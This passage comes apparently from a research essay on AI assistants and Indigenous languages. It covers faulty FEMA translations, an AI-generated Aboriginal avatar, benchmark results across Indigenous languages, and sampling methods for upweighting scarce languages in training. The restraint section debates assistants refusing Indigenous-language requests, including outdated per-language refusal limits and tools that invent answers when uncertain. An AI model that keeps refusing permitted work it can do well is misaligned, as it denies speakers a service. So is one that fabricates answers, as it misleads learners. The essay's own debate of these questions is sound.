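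A contractor who cheated is a likelier explanation for the Yup'ik papers than AI. Language models can repeat passages they have seen, but ChatGPT's Cree had invented words and loose grammar, not sentences from one old book. ChatGPT also wasn't available to the public until the end of November 2022, and staff of Alaska's congressional delegation had received the faulty Iñupiaq version in October. KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation* (2023) found no record that the company had ever worked in Alaska's Indigenous languages, and High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services* calls the work "potentially fraudulent". The company refunded the $3,385 it had billed for the two languages but never explained how the errors arose. Copying doesn't account for the Inuktitut brochure, so a translation program may have been involved there.

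The papers still support one premise of restraint, that false text gets through when the people handling it can't read it. Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesperson, was suspicious from the start because the work looked strange to him, but the agency still sent it to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. Holton noted that many residents can struggle through an English version, so plain English would probably have served them better than false Yup'ik. FEMA maintained that nobody lost aid because of the errors, but they were still an insult. Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former federal official whose mother was beaten at school for speaking her language, said she couldn't describe how she felt seeing the government hand out such papers.

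In response, FEMA now uses only Alaska-based vendors for these languages and has a second person review every translation, according to High Country News' *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster*. The use of AI became a serious question after another typhoon, Halong, in October 2025, when a company that combines AI with human translators began recruiting Yup'ik speakers. Sally Samson, a professor of Yup'ik language and culture, doubted that AI could master the syntax or convey a Yup'ik view of the world. FEMA didn't answer directly when asked whether it has any policy on AI.

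Restraint is less necessary when a speaker of the language can correct a machine's draft before anyone relies on it. This can work for an official notice that thousands of people will read, but not for a private chat, where only the person who asked sees the answer.

### Bush Legend

People can also use video tools to invent a speaker. In December 2025, videos of an AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren began to appear on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. He introduces snakes, crocodiles and rare parrots, sometimes with ochre on his skin and a didgeridoo playing. Keagan Mason, a creator in New Zealand who is not an Indigenous Australian, makes the videos for an account named Bush Legend. By January 2026 the account had nearly 200,000 followers, many of whom seemed to think Jarren was real. The page descriptions mentioned that the visuals were digital, but *Social media accounts featuring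 AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026) reports that the account used a filter to delete comments calling the videos AI-generated.

Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University in Sydney, criticised the account in an essay republished by Live Science as *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. Worrell argues that Jarren's jewellery and body paint imitate practices without the culture that gives them meaning, and that any money he earns should go to the communities he imitates. Worrell also argues that he gives other Australians a more "palatable" substitute for real Aboriginal people, having read comments that praised Jarren while insulting all other Indigenous people.

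Mason first replied through the character, Jarren, who told critics in a video that the channel was "simply about animal stories" and that they could scroll on, as described in Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country*. Mason gave a fuller answer in Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind 'digital blackface' controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026), saying that the project is about wildlife and conservation, that it doesn't speak for any cultural group, and that he has always labelled it as digitally created. He also said he was open to respectful dialogue.

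Worrell had already asked why, in that case, the series needed the likeness of an Aboriginal man, and Mason's answer doesn't settle the question. Facts about crocodiles are equally true whoever presents them, but Jarren's appearance suggests Aboriginal knowledge of the land, with no Aboriginal person behind it. This is tokenism, and making the facts more accurate wouldn't fix it.

The critics want different things. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media said that non-Indigenous people who make such content must engage with Indigenous people, which is a demand for community control. Terri Janke, a lawyer of Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam descent, came closer to restraint when she objected that the avatar "takes space from real First Nations voices". Her objection could stand even if an Aboriginal community had approved of Jarren, because real rangers would still be competing with him for viewers.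 But a video tool that refused to depict Aboriginal people would be a crude remedy, because it would stop Aboriginal filmmakers as well as people like Mason.

### Whether silence is another erasure

The main objection to restraint is that refusing to use Indigenous languages repeats a past injustice. Schools punished children for speaking Yup'ik and Ojibwe, and an assistant that converses easily in Norwegian would tell those children's grandchildren that it can't help them in those languages. This could count as erasure by Liu and colleagues' definition, and it denies speakers a service that others have. Taiuru's point that young people don't use Māori where technology doesn't support it also applies here.

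Some of the people closest to these languages are building AI tools for them. In October 2026, while leading figures in AI were calling for a pause, Baker (2026) reported in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that developers in the Inuit homelands of Canada were continuing to work on Inuktitut language technology, which they want to keep in community ownership. A Choctaw computer scientist has made a chatbot that converses in Choctaw. These developers evidently don't think the safest course is for AI to avoid their languages, though they don't want just any company to build the tools.

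Supporters of restraint can reply that an assistant needn't refuse the whole subject. It can explain in English how Cree verbs work, give the words it has good grounds for, and send the learner to a dictionary such as the one Arppe's laboratory maintains. The learner gets less text this way, but more of it is real Cree. A false answer is also harder to fix than a missing one, because it may have spread to other websites before anyone corrects it. This reply is good for a learner with time to spare. It is weaker for a Yup'ik elder who reads little English and has to claim disaster aid this week, although a garbled translation wouldn't help that elder either.

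Sending people to speakers can also overburden those speakers. The teachers in Lewis's small circle couldn't answer every user who wants a Cree sentence, and many languages have far fewer teachers.

Restraint also depends on an assistant recognising the limits of its knowledge, which is hardest in small languages. David Gerhard, a computer scientist at the University of Manitoba, told APTN News that generative tools sometimes make up an answer when they have little information. Because instructing such a model to stop when it is unsure isn't enough, developers would have to set limits for each language based on tests of what the model gets right. They would also have to revise those limits with each new model, or an assistant could go on refusing to write Inuktitut long after it had learned to write it well.

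## How well assistants know Indigenous languages, and how this is tested

To set limits for each language, a developer needs to know what its model can do in each one. Supporters of wider coverage also need to know where assistants fail, and a community that refuses to share its data needs to know what assistants can already do without it. Researchers have tested assistants in few Indigenous languages, and many of the detailed results come from models that developers have since replaced.

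### Thirteen languages of Latin America

Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, gave three tasks to models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. The first task was to identify the language of a sentence. When the only wrong options were large languages such as English and French, every model was right at least 94 percent of the time. When the models had to name the language without being given options, the best one averaged 48 percent, including its score on Spanish.

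The second task tested understanding. The researchers gave the model a Spanish sentence with a missing word, such as one saying that a place "has 20 ___ a day", and had it choose between calories, books, volunteers and dollars. They then repeated the question with the full sentence in Guarani, which gives the answer to anyone who can read it. They had already removed the questions that another model could answer from the Spanish alone. If a model did better with the Guarani sentence, it had probably understood some of it.

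The table gives the results for the three strongest models, in the order GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Language | Speakers | Named correctly, without options (%) | Points gained from the Indigenous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7.2 million | 97 / 100 / 100 | 34 / 36 / 45 |
| Guarani | 6.5 million | 100 / 100 / 100 | 40 / 23 / 42 |
| Nahuatl | 1.6 million | 99 / 99 / 99 | 26 / 29 / 39 |
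| Aymara | 1.7 million | 99 / 95 / 100 | 22 / 3 / 31 |
| Wayuunaiki | 420,000 | 92 / 58 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 9 |
| Awajún | 53,000 | 0 / 40 / 20 | 10 / 11 / 12 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 26,000 | 13 / 1 / 5 | 8 / 11 / 11 |
| Otomí | 300,000 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 1 / 10 |
| Wixárika | 35,000 | 9 / 0 / 7 | 5 / 6 / 7 |
| Bribri | 7,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 4 |
| Chatino | 5,000 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 8 / −1 / 3 |
| Asháninka | 70,000 | 9 / 52 / 42 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
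| Rarámuri | 70,000 | 5 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 3 / −1 |

The models clearly understood some Quechua, Guarani and Nahuatl. GPT-4.1 and Gemini also understood some Aymara, but DeepSeek hardly benefited from it. For Asháninka, Chatino and Rarámuri, no model benefited enough to rule out luck.

Recognising a language was a poor sign of understanding it. GPT-4.1 named Wayuunaiki correctly 92 percent of the time, but reading it did not improve the model's score. An assistant could tell a Wayuu user which language they had written in without understanding the message. GPT-4.1 never named Awajún correctly, yet reading it raised the score by 10 points, perhaps because the second task's prompt gave the language's name or because some sentences contained Spanish loanwords.

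Of the 13 languages, only the five that the models named most reliably have their own Wikipedia. The Wayuunaiki Wikipedia has just 695 articles. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that models may learn to connect a language with its name from Wikipedia pages, though languages with a Wikipedia may simply have more text elsewhere online.

Identifying a language also seems to depend heavily on spelling. In a version of the test with 14 options, GPT-4.1 identified 37 percent of the Wixárika sentences, but 96 percent after seeing one example sentence from each language. One sentence isn't enough to learn a language, so the model must have been matching letter patterns. Even with four examples, however, it identified only 18 percent of the Rarámuri sentences.

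The third task tested grammar, such as the tense of a verb, and covered only Nahuatl and Bribri. On Nahuatl, the three strongest models scored between 55 and 66 percent, while the smaller models scored close to the 27 percent expected from guessing. On Bribri, a language of Costa Rica, every model scored between 19 and 29 percent, where guessing would give 22 percent.

### Writing in the language

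None of these tasks required a model to write in an Indigenous language, but the study by LLYC and the Inter-American Development Bank's IDB Lab that produced the 54 percent figure did. In *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages*, Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-3 and Llama 3 to write articles and emails and to summarise texts in seven languages: Quechua, Guarani, Aymara, Nahuatl, K'iche', Mapuche and Tupi-Guarani.

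The 54 percent figure counts answers that were "apparently correct", which seems to mean only that they came in the right language and didn't break down. Another 35 percent came in a different language, and 11 percent mixed languages or repeated words in a loop. These three groups add up to 100 percent, which leaves no category for answers in good Quechua that were wrong.

The quality scores are more informative. The researchers rated expression, comprehension and cultural fit, with Spanish set at 10. Quechua averaged 3.7, Nahuatl 3.4, Guarani 2.8, Aymara 2.5 and K'iche' 1.3. The overall results leave out Mapuche and Tupi-Guarani. Basque scored 6.9. It has about a tenth as many speakers as Quechua but about 60 times as many web pages, which supports the argument that missing text is a large part of the problem.

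Open models did far worse than proprietary ones. In Nahuatl, they averaged 1.2, against 4.9 for proprietary models. This matters for communities that want to run a model on their own computers, which they can do only with an open one.

The study has serious weaknesses. Machine translators, or the models themselves, produced the questions in the Indigenous languages, so some of the low scores may reflect bad questions. The researchers also judged some answers by translating them back into Spanish. The cultural fit score doesn't seem to measure culture very well. K'iche' got only 0.4 for expression but 2.9 for cultural fit, the highest cultural fit score of the five Indigenous languages. Answers also earn points on that score for avoiding offensive words and using a suitable tone, which a model can do without knowing anything about K'iche' life.

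### Newer models

The models that Vasselli and colleagues tested all date from spring 2025 or earlier, and those in the Development Bank study are older, so neither study shows what assistants can do now.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a study in which the translation company RWS tested 53 models on 30 languages, including Cusco Quechua, Guarani and Fijian. In one task, each model translated English sentences into a language and back again, and a panel of AI judges compared the result with the original. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86, on a logarithmic scale) with a language's share of Common Crawl, the public web archive. Models did much worse in small languages, but the gap narrowed with each new generation. The scores from 2025 therefore probably understate what current assistants can do, at least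 in translation.

In the other task, models had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored only 0.36 across the languages. The models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. Linguists had picked the sentences that leading models found hardest, so the score doesn't show how often assistants misjudge everyday grammar. Still, the results suggest that an assistant is a poor proofreader, which matters to a learner who asks whether a sentence is right.

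Translating there and back also has a weakness, because a model might produce odd Quechua that it can still translate back into perfect English. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge this old objection and cite other research in which good round trips usually meant good translations, but a Quechua speaker would still have to read the Quechua to be sure.

Beyond the Americas, *Nsanku* (2026) covers 43 languages of Ghana, 42 of which had never appeared in a major translation test. Many belong to small communities, though not all are Indigenous in the UN's sense. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 did best, but no model was both good and consistent across the languages. All the test sentences came from scripture, which is often in models' training data, so everyday text might be harder. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) proposes a similar test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama,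 two languages of Namibia, but has no results yet.

### What a translated test leaves out

A good translation score is weak evidence that a model knows how a language's speakers live. Most tests in small languages can't measure this knowledge, because researchers wrote them in English first. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 benchmarks made up of 242 datasets. Counting each language in each dataset as one instance, it found that 56 percent of instances were translated from English, 36 percent were written in the language itself, and 8 percent were partly adapted.

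Suppose a test asks in Aymara about a baseball game in Ohio. Even if the Aymara is perfect, a model can answer by translating the question into English and using what it knows about Ohio. If it fails, it may have misunderstood the Aymara or known too little about baseball. In either case, the test doesn't measure what the model knows about an Aymara wedding. But translating one English test into 50 languages is cheaper than writing 50 local tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the benchmarks with the most languages also tended to have the least local content.

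Another fault of translated tests is that a model may have seen the English questions and answers during training. Earlier studies found that this also raises its scores on the translations, so an apparent gain in a small language may come partly from memorizing the English test.

Small languages are also tested on fewer kinds of task, typically one to three, compared with 14 for the largest languages. Most of these tasks are translation and sorting texts into categories, and safety tests are almost entirely missing. The researchers also report that no Oceanic languages, such as Māori, Hawaiian or Samoan, appear in the tests. Coverage of the Pacific is certainly thin, but this is probably an overstatement, because FLoRes, a well-known translation dataset that they discuss, has a Māori version.

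Most tests also use writing, although many Indigenous languages are mainly spoken. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) measured what written tests can miss in Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. The team trained a translation program on written Nheengatu and scored it out of 100 by how closely its output matched human translations. It scored about 60 on dictionary sentences and 30 on articles of the constitution, but only 23 on ordinary conversation. After the team added 3,408 pairs of sentences to the training data, a third of them from transcribed speech, the conversation score roughly doubled while the written scores barely changed. Written tests alone would have shown almost no benefit from the new data.

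This scoring method also gives low scores to correct answers. Written Nheengatu has at least four spelling traditions, and one output that differed from the human version mainly in its accents scored 42. Yet a perfect translation repeated three times would still score 71. Carraro and colleagues conclude that speakers need to judge the output. The researchers plan to arrange this but haven't yet done so.

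### Te Hiku's test for te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media had Māori speakers examine the standard tests and then built its own. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues described in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024) how they had marked two widely used datasets as they would a student's work. FLoRes-101 consists of 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professional translators put into 101 languages. FLEURS contains recordings of people reading about two thousand of those sentences aloud.

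The Māori version was poor. A translator had described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. Many sentences followed English word order or misused small grammatical words, as beginners often do, and macrons (the marks for long vowels) were often wrong. Only four people seemed to have read the text aloud. Two of them had poor pronunciation, and some misread the text. Only four sentences mentioned Māori people, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. A program that matched this dataset perfectly would reproduce the translators' and readers' mistakes.

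The team's own benchmark, Te Taumata, tests speech recognition using recordings from Te Hiku's archive. To represent the kind of Māori it most wanted to preserve, the team first chose four native speakers born before 1930 who had grown up with little English at home. Some had worked in public life, and others had mostly used the language with family. The team then added three men and three women from younger generations, including people who had learned Māori as adults. The elders talk about their childhoods, going to war and forgotten plants for treating pain, while the younger speakers discuss politics, health care and entertainment. The benchmark also includes recordings of community meetings where people switch between Māori and English, and a separate set in New Zealand English.

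| | FLEURS (Māori) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Words | 30,794 | 89,277 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |
| Source | Translated Wikipedia sentences, read aloud | Interviews, broadcasts and community meetings |

The share of words that Te Hiku's recogniser got wrong on Te Taumata fell from 27 to 10 percent over successive versions. As it got better at recognising the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on FLEURS might have thrown out the better model. The team also accepted slightly worse results for some younger and bilingual speakers because the community had made the elders' speech its priority, a choice that an outside company would have had no good way of making.

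Te Taumata favours the dialect of the Far North, and men dominate the bilingual recordings because they do most of the talking at the meetings. It tests only whether a program recognises spoken words correctly, so it can't show whether ChatGPT writes good Māori or describes Māori customs accurately. Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect the community's control over it. This keeps the recordings out of other companies' training data, but makes it hard for outsiders to check the results.

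### Picking the right answer and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural knowledge with 296 questions about the Igbo of southern Nigeria, on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. The team wrote the questions from Igbo sources, native speakers checked them, and the team dropped or changed any they couldn't agree on. Igbo has around 30 million speakers, far more than almost any Indigenous language in this section, so assistants would probably do worse on questions about a smaller people's culture.

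Eight models answered each question in two ways, by choosing one of four options and by explaining the answer in a few sentences. A native-speaking linguist marked the explanations for 59 of the questions. On those questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, chose the right option 97.2 percent of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0 percent of the time. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5 percent of the time.

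The answer options account for some of this gap. One wrong option for a proverb about sharing within the family is that people must divide resources into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". An experienced test-taker could rule this out without knowing anything about the Igbo. Several models got about 99 percent of the multiple-choice questions right in English, which also suggests that the wrong options were too easy to spot. The multiple-choice questions in *TALES*, the Indian story study, may have had the same fault.

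For six of the eight models, asking in English instead of Igbo didn't significantly change the accuracy of the explanations. The linguist marked 93 percent of the English explanations as mainly invented and 4 percent as correct. The writing was usually worse in Igbo, and the two smallest models mostly produced nonsense or repeated themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, gave more accurate explanations in Igbo. For most of these models, better Igbo grammar alone wouldn't have fixed the answers, because the knowledge was missing in English too.

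Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini mark the answers. It gave the same score as the linguist for language quality in 91 percent of cases, but on whether an answer was true to Igbo culture, the two agreed little more than would be expected by chance, and Gemini was much too generous. Developers who use an AI judge to save money may therefore be badly misled about how well their assistant represents a culture, even if the language scores are fair.

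The exact percentages are uncertain because only one linguist marked the 59 questions, and a second might have been less strict. The models are also old, and several are small. But strict marking alone can't explain GPT-4o mini's 85-point gap, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about cultural knowledge that rests on multiple-choice scores.

### Which languages nobody has tested

A few claims about ability are fairly safe. The best models understand a useful amount of Quechua, Guarani, Nahuatl and Aymara, and handle them better than most smaller languages of the Americas. Models translate better where the web has more text, and newer models are closing some of the gap. Much less evidence supports the claim that assistants write any of these four languages well. In the one study that tested writing, none of the four scored even half as high as Spanish, and it isn't safe to assume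 that newer models have caught up until speakers have read what they write. No study described here tested knowledge of customs and history with open questions written by an Indigenous people of the Americas or the Pacific.

For most languages, there is no evidence of how well assistants know them. Marivate (2026) estimates in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that benchmarks cover fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 Indigenous languages of the Americas. In Africa, they cover fewer than 80 of 2,144 languages. The main collection for Southeast Asia includes 36 of about 1,300 languages.

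Assistants probably do worse in untested languages than in tested ones, because researchers choose languages for which they can find text and speakers, and models tend to do better in those languages. Burkert and colleagues required each language to have a settled spelling and an official body that sets the standard, which ruled out Kurdish and would rule out many Indigenous languages. An assistant's average score over "100 languages" is therefore almost no guide to how well it knows Rarámuri.

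More testing would help, but it needs people who know the language and culture well enough to judge open-ended answers. Marivate argues that the shortage of such people is now as serious a bottleneck as the shortage of data, and that projects often pay them little or nothing. If a language has a dozen fluent speakers, marking a chatbot's answers takes time they could spend teaching, and they may reasonably decide to teach instead.

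## Whether giving a small language more weight in training helps

A developer whose model handles Quechua poorly can collect more Quechua text or train the model on its existing Quechua text more often. Supporters of wider coverage want both. Collecting text takes time and money and, on the community-control view, permission. Using existing text more often, called upweighting, adds almost no expense because it changes only how the training software selects text. In the experiments so far, moderate upweighting usually helped models predict or recognise small languages. Heavy upweighting harmed text models, but the harm to speech recognisers was less clear.

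### How temperature sampling divides the text

Drawing text at random from the whole collection gives each language the same share of the training as it has of the collection. The standard way to even out the shares is temperature sampling, which draws a language with |L| words in proportion to |L|^(1/τ), where τ is the "temperature", which the developer picks. At τ = 1 the shares stay the same. As τ rises they move closer together, and at a very high τ every language gets nearly the same amount.

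Suppose a collection has a trillion (10^12) words of English and a million (10^6) words of a small language, and the model will train on 100 billion (10^11) words. At τ = 1, the model trains on about 100,000 words of the small language, a tenth of what is available. At τ = 3.3, English has a weight of 10^(12/3.3), or about 4,330, and the small language has a weight of 10^(6/3.3), or about 66. The small language therefore makes up 1.5 percent of the training text, or 1.5 billion words. Only a million exist, so the model trains on each of them about 1,500 times.

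| τ | Small language's share of the run | Words drawn | Times the model reads each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.01% | 10 million | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 100 million | 100 |
| 3.3 | 1.5% | 1.5 billion | 1,500 |
| Very high | 50% | 50 billion | 50,000 |

These temperatures are realistic, since *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists five well-known multilingual models whose developers chose values between 1.43 and 3.33. In the web collection behind one of them, English had 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, the smallest language included. A training run of a trillion tokens at τ = 3.33 repeated the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, and most Indigenous languages have far less text than it does.

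### The hundredth reading of the same page

In its first few passes over a text, a model mostly learns patterns that also hold elsewhere, such as word endings and word order. Later, it gets better at predicting that text mainly by memorising its sentences, and it gets worse at predicting new text in the same language. Engineers call this overfitting. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a model trained only on one small dataset, for 100 passes. Its error on new text fell until the sixteenth pass, then rose for the rest of the training and ended well above its level after the first pass.

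A model learns a small language better when its training data also includes plenty of unrepeated text in a large one. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 small models on such mixtures. For most runs they used German as a stand-in for a small language, limiting it to between 50 million and a billion tokens, and they repeated some runs with French and Swahili. The models could usefully be trained on the scarce text 15 to 20 times. The usual rule of thumb had been about four times, but Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) derived it from models trained repeatedly on their whole dataset.

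Sedova and colleagues also give a formula for how much repeated text is worth. Reading a text r times is worth as much as having this many times more fresh text:

1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

The constant r₁ comes from fitting the formula to real training runs. If it were 10, four readings of the text would be worth about as much as having 3.6 times as much text, and 20 readings about 9.5 times as much. At 1,500 readings the figure would be 11, and more readings would not raise it. The full formula also includes a penalty that grows with the small language's share of the run, so extra weight does net harm once the benefit levels off.

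The best share of training for a scarce language depends on the size of the model. With 50 million tokens of German, it fell from 9.5 percent for the smallest model to 1.9 percent for one about five times as large. Larger models memorise faster, but at their best setting they still predicted the scarce language better than smaller ones did. All of these models are tiny compared with a commercial assistant, and even the smallest German set is much bigger than a million words. In runs with two scarce sources, the smallest sets did best at around 30 readings, which suggests that very small amounts of text can usefully be repeated more often, though 30 is still far below 1,500.

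Memorising causes problems beyond poor prediction. Chung and colleagues warn that it makes a model more likely to retain private or sensitive content. If the text includes a family's account of its own history, a model trained on it hundreds of times may reproduce it word for word for a stranger. The damage can also spread to other languages. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times could hurt a model as much as halving its size.

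### Capping the repeats

Chung and colleagues proposed UniMax to avoid this. The developer sets a maximum number of times that each language's text can be read in training. The software then goes through the languages from smallest to largest, giving each an equal share of the remaining training unless that would exceed the maximum. In that case, the language gets only the maximum, and the larger languages divide the rest.

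With a maximum of ten, the small language in the example above would get ten million words and English would get the rest. A temperature of 1.5 gives the same result there. But in a real collection, one temperature has to apply to a hundred languages of very different sizes, and a value that suits Swahili may be far too high for Yoruba, whereas the maximum adjusts to each language.

In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, temperature sampling at τ = 3.33 led to no visible overfitting on Yoruba in the smallest model, weak overfitting in the next and obvious overfitting in the largest. Models trained with UniMax, whose cap was meant to prevent this, showed no sign of it. UniMax brought a modest gain on questions that native speakers had written in nine languages. Models scored 81.2 with natural shares, 82.8 with temperature sampling and 83.1 with UniMax. English made up 47.7 percent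 of the training under natural shares and about 1 percent under UniMax, but the larger share improved the English answers by only about 1 percent.

A cap on repetition protects a small language from harm but gives it little weight. A million words repeated ten times still make up only a ten-thousandth of the training run. Chung and colleagues worked with about a hundred languages with a real presence on the web, and thought that covering thousands would probably take other methods. They also asked whether a language is the right unit, and suggested giving each speaker equal weight instead. This would give Javanese more weight and Icelandic less, but a language with a few thousand speakers would get almost none.

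The closest thing to an Indigenous test case comes from Sweden. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) continued training small English models on twelve languages, including Northern Sámi. They had 75 million tokens of Northern Sámi, about 700 times less than they had of Finnish, and used all of it six times in training. The tests measured how efficiently a model predicted text and whether it scored a correct sentence above one with a single wrong word form. On most of the twelve languages, including Northern Sámi, the new models matched or beat general models from Google and Alibaba with up to 22 times as many parameters. Training on the languages together rather than separately also helped Northern Sámi more consistently than the other eleven.

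So a small model can learn a fair amount of Sámi grammar from a modest amount of text repeated a few times in training. But Glocker and colleagues didn't vary the cap on repetition, and we can't tell from their results whether six passes through the text are better than two or twenty.

Software can also adjust the weights during training. In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) sampled a language more often while the model still matched that language's sentences poorly to their English translations. This raised average scores by only about 0.6 points compared with giving every language an equal share. In the model they studied most closely, low-resource languages missing from the original training data gained 1.4 points, while those already in it gained nothing. The experiment tested a short extra stage after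 pretraining, so the method might work differently during pretraining.

### What the extra weight multiplies

Temperature sampling and UniMax set how much of the training data comes from each language, but they don't change what that language's text contains. If a language's web text is mostly scripture, giving it ten times the weight trains the model on ten times as much scripture, and the model still learns little about how people talk at work.

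Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, describe a similar imbalance across the large public collections, which contain too much formal and religious text and too little dialect and casual language. They conclude that a bigger collection doesn't reliably bring broader coverage. Their own translation system, built at Meta for 1,600 languages, relied on both existing and new material, including sentences that people translated by hand into more than a hundred very small languages. By their count, it raised the number of languages that models understand reasonably well from about 200 to over 400. But their broadest test of how well the system writes used Bible translations, so a system that had learned only biblical language could have done well on it.

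Many pages are also labelled with the wrong language. Marathi has more than 80 million speakers, yet when researchers checked the pages labelled Marathi in one popular collection, only 40 percent were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the remaining tenth wasn't language at all. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes another very large collection, reports that labelling is often harder for smaller languages. When most pages labelled as a small language are actually in a larger neighbouring language, most of the extra weight goes to the larger one.

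Stricter filters leave better-labelled text but remove much of the data. Chung and colleagues kept only pages whose language the software had identified with at least 95 percent confidence, which removed 86 percent of the text labelled as Welsh. The pages they inspected in several languages were clearly better labelled afterwards, but a filter this strict may also remove real Welsh that looks unusual. Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language after finding that Swahili models did best with a low one. Even that low threshold removed almost 65 percent of the Swahili documents.

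The share of small-language text that is machine-translated is harder to measure, and none of these papers reports it, though the bot-written Cebuano Wikipedia and the nonsense in the Greenlandic one show how large it can be in a single source. Some developers add machine-made text deliberately. Alastruey and colleagues used back-translation, in which a program translates real sentences to produce pairs for training. This can work well if the program translates well. If it doesn't, upweighting means the model is trained on each invented word many more times, and the word may then return to the web in the model's output.

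Repeating only the cleanest text is also risky. In an English experiment, Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the best 1 percent of a collection with using the best 10 percent less often. The larger, slightly worse selection gave clearly better results. This may not hold for a small language, because the worse pages in their experiment were still in English, while a looser filter for Northern Sámi might let in pages in Finnish.

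### What large languages lose

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, measured what happens to English as a model takes on more languages. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every 3-billion-parameter model read 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. They ran each version with natural shares and again at τ = 3.3. The table gives the English loss, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, and the average score on English tests:

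| Other languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, τ = 3.3 | English tests, natural shares (%) | English tests, τ = 3.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

With natural shares, going from 25 to 400 languages made almost no difference to English, which isn't surprising because the smallest languages got almost no weight. At τ = 3.3, the English loss rose steadily but only slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. This is like going from about 14.5 equally likely choices for the next token to about 15.

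The amount of English text stayed the same throughout, so English didn't get worse for lack of text. Foroutan and colleagues mainly blame noise, since a higher temperature makes the model train on more bad text from very small languages. They add that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which make up less of the training data when the shares are more even. In runs with no English in the training data, the model still predicted English better when it had trained on more text from the 25 largest other languages.

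The second explanation probably accounts for more of the gap in test scores. Temperature sampling lowered English scores by about seven points even with only 25 other languages, all of them large, so noise from tiny languages can't have caused that drop. Noise better explains the slow rise in loss as the team added languages. The team could have tested the noise explanation directly by cleaning the small languages' text and training again, but didn't.

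Across their runs without English, performance in English had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of Quechuan languages and −0.96 with the share of Algonquian languages, which include Cree and Ojibwe. Because the shares of small languages rose and fell together in these runs, the correlations don't show that Quechua or Cree in particular makes a model worse at English.

The study provides less evidence on whether small languages gain. Its results for other languages are weighted averages over groups that include only the 200 largest, so an improvement in the 350th wouldn't show up. It does show that one language can get a larger share of the training without harming the others if the total amount of training grows. In a test with 30 languages, English could rise to 60 percent without hurting the others, as long as the amount of text in those others stayed the same.

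Commercial developers have reasons to protect their main languages. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model focused on Russian, whose developers chose its twelve languages by business priority and available data. In their trials, temperature sampling and UniMax both improved the smaller languages but weakened English and Russian, so they kept each language's natural share of the data. The smaller languages included Thai, which is far larger than most Indigenous languages. The weaker English results conflict somewhat with the tiny loss Chung and colleagues found under UniMax, perhaps because Chung and colleagues trained their models further on the same kind of question as the test, which can hide differences from pretraining.

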